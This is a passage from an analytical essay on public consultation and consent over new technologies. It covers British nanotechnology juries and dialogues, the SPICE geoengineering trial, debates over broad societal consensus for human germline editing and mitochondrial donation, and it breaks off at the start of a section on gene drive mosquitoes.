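### The case against the jury, and the replies

Jasber Singh, who worked on the jury, criticises it in *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement*, arguing that it showed how far nanotechnology was from the jurors' own concerns. The jurors chose crime and drugs when they could pick the topic, and they helped to pick the witnesses. For the nanotechnology half, the organisers chose the witnesses and so decided what kind of knowledge the jurors could argue about. Most of the scientists and officials who came to listen were interested only in that half, although it was on youth crime that the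 jurors had expertise to offer.

He also complains that nothing obliged anyone in government or business to act on the recommendations, or even to explain why they had not. He thinks moving a consultation upstream does little good "if the stream is polluted", meaning that the system for directing research doesn't serve ordinary people's needs. He proposes instead that scientists start from problems a community has identified and work on solutions with its members.

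People can have a strong interest in something they would never think of raising, which weakens the complaint about remoteness. Few families in 1935 would have chosen to discuss refrigerant gases at an evening meeting, and a body that discussed only what was already on people's minds would have missed the threat to the ozone layer. But Singh is right that choosing the subject is a form of power, and that the organisers kept that power for the half of the jury process that the officials cared about.

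Parr admits that the recommendations were very general and could be called "a mixture of the obvious and the implausible", but he still thinks they matter. He points out in *NanoJury UK* that several of them reach well beyond science policy. The jurors wanted the National Health Service to offer any safe and effective new medicine to everyone without discrimination, and they said nanotechnology would be good only if it gave people more quality leisure time. No nanoscientist can deliver either of these, and Parr asks which part of government is supposed to deal with them, since he could find no mechanism for doing so.

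He also reports that the jurors asked where the public money for nanotechnology went. Nobody on the jury or its oversight panel, most of whose members were experts of some kind, could give an overview of what Britain was spending and why. A government can publish its accounts even when nobody knows the long-term effects of a new particle, so part of the jurors' ignorance had nothing to do with deep uncertainty.

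Gavelin and her colleagues think it is a mistake to judge such exercises only by whether policy changed, because participants also learn from one another. In another of the projects, a scientist could not tell a woman whether it was safe to put a sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children. The scientist then wrote a grant proposal to study how cells respond to such particles. This is good evidence for Fiorino's substantive reason, since an ordinary question exposed a gap in knowledge that a specialist then set out to study.

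The reviewers interviewed only 11 members of the public and eight scientists, all volunteers, so they may have heard mainly from people who had enjoyed taking part. Involve, which produced the review, exists to promote public participation, and several people who had run the projects sat on the group that advised it. More importantly, the defence does not answer Singh's complaint about power. If the benefit of a consultation is that scientists become more thoughtful, the public has taught them something, but they can still do as they like.

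Some participants did not want the power to decide. One participant in the research councils' exercise thought it useful to add to the experts' sense of caution, but felt it would be a step too far for participants to make the decision. Another would have counted it a success if officials had considered the group's views and then explained why they disagreed. In most of the projects, nobody had met this modest request by 2007.

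### The Nanodialogues

In 2006 Demos, a London think tank, and Lancaster University ran the Nanodialogues, a larger project to link consultations to organisations that might use them. It cost £210,000 and consisted of four exercises, each with a partner that made decisions of some kind. The government funded the project to test whether consulting early was useful, according to the Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology*.

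The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, was the partner in the first project. Thirteen people from east London met on three Saturdays, for 15 hours in total, to question experts and consider whether to use nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. They wrote 12 recommendations, the first of which was that nobody should do this until scientists knew more about the long-term effects. They also wanted companies to publish all test results, good or bad. They asked for a register of organisations working on nanotechnology, but reported that they disagreed about whether it should be compulsory.

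In its formal response, the agency remarked that the residents' discussion closely matched the one British scientists were having. The remark can be read as praise, but it also means that the residents had told the agency little it could not have heard from scientists.

*Nanodialogues Public Engagement on Nanotechnology (UK)*, an entry in the online case study collection Participedia, reports that the agency changed how it regulated nanoparticles in the environment after listening to the participants. This claim comes from a case study by Sciencewise, the government programme that had paid for the project and had an interest in its success. The academies had recommended in 2004 that people avoid releasing nanoparticles into the environment until more was known about their effects. If the agency became more cautious, the academies may have influenced it as much as the thirteen participants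 from east London did.

Two research councils, which distribute public money to scientists, were partners in another exercise, on the public's role in the councils' decisions. A group of full-time mothers with children at school and a group of young professionals who said they were interested in technology each met twice before a joint session at the councils' offices in Swindon. The four participants who attended that session wrote recommendations calling for public involvement at every level of research, in forms that varied by level. The organisers said the recommendations were meant mainly to summarise the discussion, not to inform the councils' decisions. The councils did issue a joint written response. The one practical use of the project that Participedia lists is that its results went to a 2007 meeting that considered priorities for £1.5 million of research funding.

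The other two exercises were further from government. In Zimbabwe, six community representatives and seven water scientists spent three days discussing whether nanotechnology could help provide clean water, and asked first about cost, local control and who would maintain the equipment. The consumer goods company Unilever had 28 members of the public discuss uses of nanotechnology in hair products, toothpaste and food, to test whether the public could usefully take part in corporate research.

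### What six projects had in common

Gavelin and her colleagues also examined four projects besides the jury and the Nanodialogues. Small Talk supported 20 events, mostly lectures and panel debates, for more than 1,200 people. A science centre in Bristol held debates for school students, and a think tank produced a card game about nanotechnology policy. In an earlier research project, Demos and Lancaster University brought focus groups together with scientists. The reviewers could state the costs of four projects, which together spent about £530,000.

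How the organisers recruited people affected the answers. Most of the Small Talk audience had chosen to come, and some had bought tickets. They were more supportive of nanotechnology than people in the focus groups, who were paid to attend and were not told the subject in advance. An organiser could therefore get a favourable result without lying, by advertising a lecture and recording the views of the people who came.

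The reviewers otherwise found strikingly similar views across all the methods. People welcomed medical and environmental uses, but they wanted more research into risks and doubted that government and industry could manage long-term dangers or would share the benefits fairly. Participants in earlier British consultations on genetically modified crops had said much the same. In a survey of 77 people at one Bristol event, 13 percent thought the public should vote on how to allocate research funds, 13 percent thought nanoscientists were better equipped to decide, and 52 percent wanted a three-way dialogue between government, scientists and the public.

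The reviewers concluded that people hold underlying values about how science should work, whatever the technology. A less flattering explanation is that the questions were so broad that almost any group would have given these answers. Both are probably true. An evaluator told the reviewers that some discussions had been "a bit flat" because it was hard to see what there was to discuss. One organiser said that the public and the scientists had agreed that nobody was taking responsibility for nanotechnology, and wondered what a consultation was then supposed to engage with. Early consultation therefore runs into the dilemma it is meant to solve, because asking while a society can still change more also leaves participants with less to discuss.

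Even so, participants who knew nothing about the effects of nanotechnology had plenty to say about the conditions for developing it. They asked who would test the particles, publish the results, pay, profit, and be responsible if something went wrong. A volunteer should ask much the same questions before taking a drug nobody has tried.

Experts shared the public's most common demand. In 2004, the academies had asked for research into the dangers of nanoparticles. *Britain balks at funding safety research* (Peplow, 2005) reported the Royal Society's disappointment when the government's reply committed no new money. In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society, 2006), a review two years after the original report, the academies said that the government had made so little progress that Britain had lost its early lead. Officials therefore cannot explain their inaction by calling the public's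 demand unreasonable.

Gavelin and her colleagues, who wanted the projects to succeed, found it very hard to show a clear link between public concerns and any change in regulation. Some civil servants had expected the projects to measure existing public opinion, though there was hardly any, or to produce results robust enough to count as social research. Civil servants often lacked the time to attend and assumed the final report would give them what they needed. The government had also never promised to respond to every project. By mid-2007 four of the six had reported to it or to other public bodies, and only the Environment Agency had replied formally.

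### A funding call in 2008

A later exercise avoided several of these problems by asking about one decision. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) planned to spend £15 million on nanotechnology for medicine and healthcare. The money could not cover the whole field, so the council had to pick one or two areas. It consulted academics, doctors and industry, as it normally would, and then consulted the public too.

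In the spring of 2008 a research company held workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. Each had 22 lay participants, 88 in all, who met twice. Scientists, social scientists and research council staff also attended, and many participants took the council's presence as a sign that it was serious. The participants discussed six possible uses of nanotechnology identified in the consultation with specialists.

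The participants supported the research in general and rejected excessive caution, on the grounds that the field might otherwise stagnate. They also had clear preferences, as Jones (2008), in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine*, describes:

| Possible use | How participants ranked it |
|---|---|
| Detecting disease early | Highest, because people could then change how they lived |
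| Delivering drugs to the right part of the body | Second, because serious illnesses could be treated with fewer side effects |
| Surfaces that kill germs, materials that help tissue regrow, and the discovery of new drugs | Lower |
| Devices in the body that diagnose a condition and treat it automatically | The strongest misgivings |

Scientists were excited about the automatic devices, known as "theranostics", Jones told a reporter, but the public disliked handing so much control to a gadget. A list of side effects would not have revealed this objection, because people were not afraid of a particular injury. Jones suggested that the same worry could arise about autonomous cars.

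A committee of about a dozen experts recommended which areas the council should fund, and it chose the two that the public had ranked highest. A random choice of two from the six areas would have matched the public's top two only 1 time in 15, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But doctors or companies may have favoured early diagnosis for reasons of their own. Jones, who sat on the steering committee for the workshops, says the public's views were useful alongside the others but did not settle the matter. The scientists' enthusiasm for theranostics is the best evidence that experts alone might have chosen differently.

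Press coverage overstated the public's influence. *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (Corbyn, 2008), a Times Higher Education article, reported that the council had declined to fund some research largely because of public objections. Liam Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, replied in a letter that it had set priorities for one call and still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit. A scientist who wanted to build a theranostic device could therefore apply for money elsewhere in the council. Jones added, in a comment on his Soft Machines post *What the public think about nanomedicine*, that the consultation had not changed the call's total budget.

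Jones gives all three of Fiorino's reasons for holding such dialogues. He thinks it right in principle for taxpayers to have a voice, expects their involvement to make controversial research more legitimate, and suggests, as a proposition that still needs testing, that it may lead to better decisions. He also told Corbyn that he knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined funding, and that the council would not hold one for every decision because the process was expensive and slow.

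The workshops had influence partly because they narrowed the question. Specialists had reduced the field to six topics, and the participants ranked them, which gave the committee something it could use. The Halifax jurors, who had more freedom to say what they thought, had told the government that nanotechnology should give people more time with their families, which no committee could turn into a call for proposals. But by choosing the six topics, the specialists had already made many of the decisions, and their list did not include spending the money on nurses or on cheaper versions of existing drugs.

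### A disrupted debate and a cancelled trial

In France, the national commission that organises public debates held a series of meetings on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, and protesters disrupted them so badly that some could not go ahead. One of their arguments was that to participate is to accept. They said the state was already funding nanotechnology research, so a debate could only make it look as if the public had agreed to the research.

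That argument is too strong as a general rule, because a person can go to a meeting to say no, and the Halifax jurors did not promise to accept anything by turning up. But it is a reasonable worry where organisers later describe attendance as support. The disruption also stopped people who had come to listen or to object in the ordinary way from speaking, and nobody had chosen the protesters to refuse on their behalf.

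In Britain, people outside a geoengineering project helped to stop its planned trial. The project, SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), studied ways of reflecting sunlight by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. Its researchers planned to test the equipment by raising a balloon on a one-kilometre hose over Norfolk and spraying a small amount of water. Macnaghten and Szerszynski, in *Living the Global Social Experiment*, call it the country's first field trial of such technology.

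The water could hardly have harmed anyone, but EPSRC, one of the funders, appointed an independent panel to decide whether the trial should proceed. The panel was satisfied that the trial was safe but wanted the team to do more to explain the purpose of the work and find out what other people thought of it. Campaigners, including the ETC Group, demanded that the researchers abandon the test. EPSRC postponed it in September 2011, and the team cancelled it in May 2012. The project's leader cited the lack of rules for this kind of research and a patent application by people connected with the project, which had raised questions about who stood to profit.

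SPICE shows that a review can stop a trial when someone with control of the money has agreed in advance to wait for the review, but it doesn't show that the public refused. The psychologist Nick Pidgeon and his colleagues held workshops about the trial, and nearly all participants were willing to let it go ahead, though few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere. The objections that mattered most came from the panel, the campaigners and the researchers.

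Participants in those workshops could accept a test with water and still reject the technology it was for, a distinction that a single yes-or-no question would have hidden. Macnaghten and Szerszynski note that geoengineering is defined by its purpose, since the same particles released by accident are pollution. They warn that if those in charge changed the purpose, for example from cooling the planet to gaining a military advantage, earlier democratic consent would no longer clearly apply. The same rule limits a patient's consent to the description she agreed to.

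Their own study also raises a doubt about the nanotechnology exercises. In December 2011 they held seven focus groups of eight people and kept technical experts out, because earlier research suggested that lay people defer to an expert's way of seeing the subject. Jones regards experts who answer questions in person as the most central element of most consultations. Participants may rely on mistaken ideas if no experts are present, but may adopt the experts' view of what the question is if they are. Organisers could meet both concerns by letting people talk among themselves before the experts arrive, roughly as the focus groups that met scientists later had done.

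### Applying the three questions

The four exercises with the best prospects of influencing a British public body did as follows.

| Exercise | Could participants have said no? | Had a body with power promised to respond? | Did a decision differ from the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK, 2005 | They could criticise, but no decision depended on them | Yes, but it had not responded by 2007 | None that the reviewers could find |
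| East London inquiry, 2006 | They could advise against one use | Yes, and the agency responded | Possibly, though the academies had given similar advice |
| Research councils' workshops, 2006 | No | The councils were partners and responded in writing | No clear change; the results fed into a later funding meeting |
| EPSRC healthcare dialogue, 2008 | They could rank six topics, but not reject the programme | Yes, the council commissioned it for this decision | Probably, in the choice of topics but not the total spending |

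None of these groups could have stopped the development of nanotechnology, and only the east Londoners came close to refusing even a particular use of it. The EPSRC dialogue did best because a funding body had a real choice to make by a set date. It satisfies the last two questions, but it satisfies the first only in that people could lower a topic's priority.

Even a "yes" in every column would have left many people out. The 88 participants in 2008 were a demographic mix of people in four cities, but nobody had elected them and they could not bind anyone. The choice also affected patients outside Britain, who might use the diagnostic devices, and the people who might have benefited from theranostics had no particular place in the workshops. The council had listened to members of the public before spending public money, but that did not mean the public had consented to nanomedicine, and Blackwell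 did not claim in the letter that it had.

The consultations did not continue, although the Halifax jurors had asked for further juries as research went on, and the east Londoners for a permanent group of specialists and lay people to watch over it. A volunteer in a drug trial can change her mind as results come in, but the participants in these exercises mostly gave one answer, when least was known. Jones later wrote in Soft Machines' *Why has the UK given up on nanotechnology?* that nanotechnology had ceased to be a significant part of British science policy. Researchers still worked on drug delivery and electronics, but under other names. Anyone returning to the jurors with better information would first have had to work out which of these kinds of research they had been discussing.

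## Human germline editing: the demand for broad societal consensus

In December 2015 a committee of scientists and ethicists said that human germline editing, which makes changes to DNA that descendants inherit, should wait for broad societal consensus. The people who ran Britain's nanotechnology consultations had never promised that research would wait for the public's answer. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, had made germline editing much cheaper and easier, and a team in Guangzhou had already tried it on human embryos that could not have become babies.

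The Guangzhou experiment prompted academies in the United States, Britain and China to hold a summit in Washington. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's organising committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions about safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Eric Lander, a geneticist on the committee, had written, in almost medical terms, that the decision should require "broad societal understanding and consent". The philosopher Françoise Baylis, another member, quotes him in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017).

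### How the condition changed

The 2015 condition was strong because even perfect safety would not have satisfied it. It also applied to each proposed use separately, so public acceptance of editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease would not have counted as acceptance of editing for height.

But the committee did not explain how to tell whether a consensus existed. It asked the academies to create a permanent international forum, open to patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders, industry and the general public, among others. It also accepted that each nation has final authority over what happens on its territory, which left it unclear whether one country could proceed based on its own consensus.

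Fourteen months later, another committee, convened by the two American academies, concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Its report, the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017), listed ten requirements, including the absence of reasonable alternatives, a restriction to serious diseases and continuing public participation. It did not require public agreement. Baylis called this an about-face. She complained that the public would no longer discuss whether to edit the germline at all, only whether to go beyond treating disease.

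In partial defence, the committee observed that its requirements might prove so strict that no trial could meet them, and wrote that the purpose of consulting people was not to make them accept a technology. The National Academies' chapter on public engagement also notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical products in the United States, may legally refuse a product because it is dangerous but not because many people think its purpose immoral. Only a legislature can block a product on that ground. Congress had already used a clause in a spending law to stop the FDA from considering applications to edit embryos for pregnancy.

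In 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, also found that heritable editing could be acceptable in some circumstances, subject to "broad and inclusive societal debate". This is a weaker requirement than consensus, because a debate can end without agreement.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had altered the gene CCR5, which encodes a protein HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the girls resistant to the virus. A third edited child was born later to another couple. The fathers had HIV and the mothers did not, and China barred such couples from other forms of assisted reproduction. Clinics abroad could already help such men have uninfected children without gene editing.

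The consent forms the parents signed described the work as a project to develop an AIDS vaccine. He Jiankui failed to reproduce the natural variant of CCR5 that protects some people from HIV, so the girls carry changes that nobody had studied in a human being. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Many scientists accused He Jiankui of violating an international consensus. The following spring, in the Issues in Science and Technology essay *Human Genome Editing*, Baylis asked which consensus they meant. Governments nearly had one. A 2014 survey of 39 countries found that 25 banned heritable editing by law and four by official guidelines, while the United States blocked it through the spending clause and the other nine had unclear rules. Scientists disagreed, with some wanting a moratorium and others a way forward. Nobody had established what the public thought,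 so critics could say that He had ignored the demand for a societal consensus, but not that he had defied one.

He Jiankui made his announcement just as a second summit was opening in Hong Kong. Its organising committee called his work irresponsible and listed the flaws: a weak medical reason, a badly designed study, a failure to protect the people in it, and secrecy. The list did not include the lack of public agreement. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also omits the 2015 phrase "broad societal consensus". The committee wrote that public acceptability would probably vary between jurisdictions, and that it was time to define a "translational pathway", meaning the steps from laboratory research to clinical trials. David Baltimore, the biologist who chaired both committees, nevertheless repeated the 2015 condition, including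 the words about consensus, when he condemned He Jiankui.

Alta Charo, a law professor on the Hong Kong committee, defended the omission. She argued that critics were using the phrase as a weapon to demand an indefinite moratorium without describing what a consensus would look like. She also argued that a global consensus was "simply impossible", whether by poll or by vote. Baylis suspected that scientists disliked the condition because it would force them to share power. Baylis offered little evidence about their motives, but her suspicion and Charo's objection could both be right.

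In March 2019 Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing, partly because some scientists had focused on winning regulators' approval rather than society's agreement, Scientific American reported. The phrase returned that month in a reply from the heads of two American academies and the Royal Society. In *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework*, Dzau, McNutt and Ramakrishnan recognised a need "to achieve broad societal consensus before making any decisions". Three months earlier Dzau and McNutt had signed an editorial in *Science* that asked for a broad *scientific* consensus on how to proceed.

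Their academies then set up an international commission. In *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (National Academies and Royal Society, 2020), the commission concluded that "widespread societal engagement and approval" must come before any clinical use. It added that how to get this approval was outside its remit, and that each country would decide for itself. The bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully thought this was a step in the right direction, but argued in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Heritable human genome editing* that the social questions were too large for a couple of chapters at the end of a scientific report.

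The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, judged heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". Their minimum conditions, in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), were reasonable safety and effectiveness, legal permission and rigorous oversight. They still described public discussion as important and unfinished, but a country could meet these conditions by passing a law that many of its people opposed. Broad societal consensus, a condition in 2015, has therefore become closer to an aspiration. The 2015 condition never had legal force, and national law held clinics back in most countries.

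### Who could declare a consensus

Baylis admits that she cannot fully say what a consensus would be. She rules out both unanimity and majority rule, and looks for models in communities that decide by consensus. Quakers seek unity, which allows a member to disagree with a decision and still recognise that the meeting as a whole has reached it. In one account she cites, Navajo groups talk until everyone agrees or until the opponents no longer think their case worth pressing. Members of a women's peace camp required only that nobody feel misunderstood or denied a proper hearing.

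These models share the useful idea that a person can let a decision stand without supporting it. But they come from groups whose members meet, know one another and expect to keep making decisions together. In a Quaker meeting, a clerk states the conclusion aloud, and anyone in the room can object that the clerk has got it wrong. No one has that role for the whole world, and someone who believes that altering an embryo is a grave wrong has little reason to give way for the sake of future cooperation with strangers.

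The scientists who called for a moratorium in 2019 proposed that each nation's authorities judge whether its society had reached a consensus. That answers Charo's practical question, but it leaves the judgement to a government that may already want to proceed. Campaigners who want no superintelligence without "strong public buy-in" will also have to say who would confirm that it exists.

Baylis thinks the process of seeking consensus may matter most. If so, an independent body could certify the process even though it couldn't certify the state of opinion. It could check who took part, whether opponents had a proper hearing and whether officials answered them. This would test whether the process was fair, not whether people agreed, so a country could pass and remain bitterly divided.

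### The Australian jury and the proposed global assembly

In June 2021, researchers held a citizens' jury in Canberra's Old Parliament House to find out what informed members of the public would say about genome editing. Seven experts gave evidence to the 23 Australian jurors. The organisers had first interviewed people to map the range of opinions on the subject, and they chose jurors to reflect that range as well as the population.

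The jurors considered under what conditions human genome editing might be acceptable. Most wanted to limit it to relieving suffering, improving quality of life and reducing deaths in childhood. They thought heritable editing should wait for more safety research and public consultation. Some thought creating embryos for research was unacceptable and would remain so. The project's report, *Genome Editing*, says the recommendations mainly reflect the majority's views and warns against treating a jury's conclusions as decisive. The Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?* says the same jury was asked "to decide" when to allow gene editing.

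The Australian project was meant to feed into a global citizens' assembly, which Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Science*. At least 100 lay people would meet for a week or more, question experts and campaigners, and write recommendations. One possible question was whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. When the article appeared, the organisers were still looking for partners and money, according to CRISPR Medicine News (*Genome editing must be democratised say leading scientists and practitioners*). National juries followed, but the global assembly does not appear to have met.

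If it did meet, each of its 100 members would stand for about 80 million people, and most countries would have no member. It could not declare a consensus on the world's behalf, but it might find out whether people from very different societies object to the same things, which is hard to learn from a poll or a meeting of national academies.

### The British jury of 2022

The British jury considered only embryo editing, and all its members had experience of genetic disease. It met for four days in September 2022 at a genome research campus near Cambridge. Its organiser, Wellcome Connecting Science, is a public engagement body within the same legal entity as the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genome research centre.

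Genetic Alliance UK, a network of patient organisations, advertised for jurors, and the organisers chose 24 from 95 eligible applicants. Three withdrew because of illness, leaving 21. Involve, the charity that ran the sessions, gives the number as 22 on its website, but the breakdown in Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) adds up to 21. Seven jurors had a genetic condition, nine were parents of someone with one, and five were other close relatives.

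The organisers asked whether there were any circumstances in which a British government should consider legalising the deliberate editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. The published result is that 17 jurors agreed and four did not. The jurors had actually voted on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Position on the scale | Third day | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10: the government should be debating a change now, or close to that view | 5 | 13 |
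| 7 or 8: it should consider a change only with strong guarantees, or close to that view | 11 | 4 |
| 6: uncertain, leaning towards yes with conditions | 3 | 2 |
| 2 or 3: perhaps in future, but not now, or close to that view | 2 | 2 |
| 0: never | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four jurors on the losing side therefore leaned towards yes, and nobody ruled out a change for ever. But the question set a low bar, because a person can think that a government should consider a change in some circumstances and still expect to oppose it. Some jurors asked whether the wording favoured a yes (Curato, Parry and van Dijk, 2023, *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*). The jurors responded by listing what they would want in place before any change, including free treatment on the National Health Service, protection from insurers, and a rule that doctors should edit an embryo only if the parents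 had no alternative.

The organisers also told the jurors to assume that editing would one day be completely accurate. "How can you be so certain?" one juror asked the experts. The assumption let the jurors concentrate on ethics, and it was a sensible way to find out whether people would reject even a perfect technique. But it meant they did not consider the choice a real patient would face, in which nobody can promise accuracy.

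Even perfectly accurate editing would leave some uncertainty. The Hong Kong summit's committee had pointed out that a change to one trait may affect others, and that the effects may differ from person to person. Jurors found their own example in the sickle cell gene. People who carry one copy have some protection against malaria, so a perfectly accurate correction could also remove a benefit.

### Whom affected families speak for

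The organisers had a good reason for choosing these jurors. If Britain legalised embryo editing, families with genetic disease would probably be the first people offered it, and perhaps the only ones. Anna Middleton, who led the project, told the jurors that "this is a question really, for patients". Sophie Peet of Genetic Alliance UK said that the general public often drowns out people with rare diseases. On the all-affected principle, these families have a stronger claim than most to a say in the decision.

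However, jurors living with a disease and parents whose children had died of one disagreed about which conditions count as "serious". "Does that seriousness reduce the value of my life?" one juror asked. Those who voted low on the scale feared that editing would worsen the treatment of disabled people, and they thought that people disabled from birth were underrepresented. One juror said this was because many disabled adults had rejected everything medical by the age of 18, so parents dominate discussions of rare disease.

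Illness also changed who attended. All three people who withdrew were Black British and had sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia, both inherited blood disorders. The organisers had wanted half the jurors to be from ethnic minorities, but 13 of the 21 who took part were white British. Curato and her colleagues saw jurors from minority backgrounds raise unequal access to healthcare several times but get little response at the tables. Most jurors still thought the process fair. The evaluators had volunteered, and Curato was a lead investigator of the proposed global assembly, so they had some interest in the success of citizens' juries, but they were fairly frank about this problem.

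A panel of patients can therefore tell a government what affected families might want and what worries them, but it can't consent for other families with the same diseases, let alone for citizens who think the human genome is everybody's concern.

### What Parliament added

Britain had already legalised one kind of heritable genetic change. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a small amount of their own DNA that children inherit from their mothers. Faults in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA, which contains nearly all of a person's genes, from the mother's egg or a newly fertilised egg into one from a donor with healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

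In 2012 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), Britain's fertility regulator, consulted the public through workshops, a survey, open meetings and a questionnaire. It advised ministers in 2013 that there was general support for the technique under strict controls. The government then published draft regulations and received about 1,850 responses, roughly three in five of them opposed. The two consultations pointed in opposite directions, but organised campaigns can produce many responses of the second kind, so the result doesn't show that most people opposed the plan.

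In February 2015 members of Parliament voted by 382 to 128 to allow the technique, with their parties leaving them free to follow their consciences. The House of Lords rejected a motion for further delay by 280 to 48. In December 2016 the HFEA approved cautious use of the technique, and it must approve each patient. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births to seven women. All the babies were healthy at birth, though some had low levels of the faulty mitochondrial DNA, and nobody will know for decades how they fare as adults.

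Parliament's vote had more authority than the Cambridge jury's, even though its majority was smaller. In the Commons 75 percent of those voting were in favour, compared with 81 percent on the jury. But MPs could have refused, and the technique would then have remained illegal. Their vote bound the people who disagreed, and voters could look up how each member had voted and vote them out. Parliament also wrote limits into the law, allowing only two named techniques and only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, whereas the jury could only recommend limits.

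The jurors had four days to think, while the final Commons debate lasted 90 minutes, although MPs could draw on years of scientific reviews and consultations. A better procedure might have a jury deliberate first and require Parliament to respond to it before voting.

The vote produced collective consent, but only for Britain. In April 2016 a child was born in Mexico after a New York clinic used a similar method, avoiding American law by transferring the embryo abroad. From 2017 a clinic in Kyiv used another version to treat infertility, a purpose that British law does not allow.

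### Descendants who inherit the change

Neither a parliament nor a jury can get the consent of the children who would be born with edited genes. Baylis lists the impossibility of getting their consent among the main ethical objections to germline editing. Taken alone, the objection would rule out too much, since no child consents to being conceived or to inheriting a disease that the parents could have avoided. Parents also consent to risky operations on newborns, and the law accepts this if the operation is in the child's interests.

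Editing is harder to justify in this way, because parents can often avoid the disease by having a clinic create several embryos, test them and transfer one that lacks the faulty gene. The 2020 commission therefore proposed limiting any early use to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with no such option or a very poor one. An option counted as very poor if a quarter or fewer of the couple's embryos would be free of the disease and at least one round of testing had already failed. The commission also said doctors should never edit a healthy embryo, so that no child would bear the risks without the possible benefit. These rules protect the child but don't amount to the child's consent.

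Later generations can inherit the edit too, though ordinary inheritance limits how many people carry it. Suppose a woman carries an edit in one of her two copies of a gene, and she and all her descendants have two children each with partners who lack it. Each child of a carrier has an even chance of inheriting the edit. The tenth generation has 1,024 descendants, of whom on average only one carries it. The edit does not spread through the population, but it and any mistake in it may still be present after 250 years, long after the people who agreed to it have died.

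Scientists would want to follow those descendants to find out whether the edit had harmed them. In 2017 the American committee required follow-up over several generations that respects personal autonomy, so a grandchild could refuse to take part. If enough of them refused, later parents would have to choose with less information than the original parents had hoped to provide. The Cambridge jurors faced a similar problem when they proposed legal protection against discrimination for edited people and asked how many generations it should cover. When they ranked 16 topics by importance, clarity about consent came last, with four votes.

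### How much influence people had

The three questions about influence that applied to the nanotechnology exercises give these answers:

| Exercise | Could participants have said no? | Had a body with power promised to respond? | Did a decision differ from the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian jury, 2021 | They could advise against editing, but no decision depended on them | The programme included a response from decision-makers | None is evident |
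| British jury, 2022 | They could vote no, but the existing ban would have continued either way | No | No |
| Consultations on mitochondrial donation, 2012 to 2014 | They could object, but ministers kept the decision | Yes, the government had asked for views on its own proposals | Ministers went ahead despite the hostile responses |
| Votes in Parliament, 2015 | Yes | Parliament had the power itself | No, it approved the government's regulations |

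The Australian organisers say that national agencies received their jury's report well, according to the University of Canberra, but this may not lead to a decision. No government body commissioned the British jury, and Curato and her colleagues wrote that nobody expected an official response. The British organisers planned a briefing for policymakers, but a student essay, *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), found that it was still unavailable two years later.

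Parliament also gets a "no" in the last column, but this does not count against it, because it agreed to the plan after having a real opportunity to reject it. The jurors in Cambridge knew they had no such opportunity. When asked what they realistically expected, most hoped to contribute to a wider conversation, and one feared that others would twist the recommendations for selfish ends.

### Companies and law reform since 2025

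In May 2025 professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. But later that year Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another American company, Manhattan Genomics, also aims to correct disease genes in embryos. Preventive's founder has said that it will not try to start a pregnancy unless research shows that the technique is safe.

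The law has changed less. Congress has repeatedly renewed the clause that stops the FDA from considering such trials. In Britain it remained illegal in 2025 to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and legalising it would take a full Act of Parliament, whereas mitochondrial donation needed only regulations under an existing one. In 2023 the HFEA asked the government to modernise fertility law so that it could keep up with new science. A more flexible law might let ministers permit a new technique quickly, with less parliamentary debate than mitochondrial donation received. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, which started a dispute over whether the country's health law forbids it.

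Companies have a reason to fund research on the safety half of the 2015 condition, because a company that solves the problem could sell the result. They don't have the same reason to fund a search for consensus, which might end in a refusal. The academies that announced the condition did not assign anyone to meet it.

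## Gene drive mosquitoes: community agreement in place of individual consent

Researchers who hope to release modified mosquitoes to fight malaria seek the public's agreement as part of their work. The largest group, Target Malaria, is a non-profit consortium with partners in Europe and Africa, funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy. It has promised not to go ahead in any village that doesn't agree. Roberts and Thizy (2022), in *Articulating ethical principles guiding Target Malaria's engagement strategy*, report that about 20 of its staff worked with communities in Burkina Faso, Mali and Uganda. For a long time, a single person handled international contact with interested groups and the public.

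Delphine Thizy, who co-wrote that paper, advised Target Malaria on engagement, and people connected with the project wrote most of the detailed accounts of its work in villages. These accounts are unusually open about problems, but there are few independent ones to compare them with.

### Why nobody can opt out

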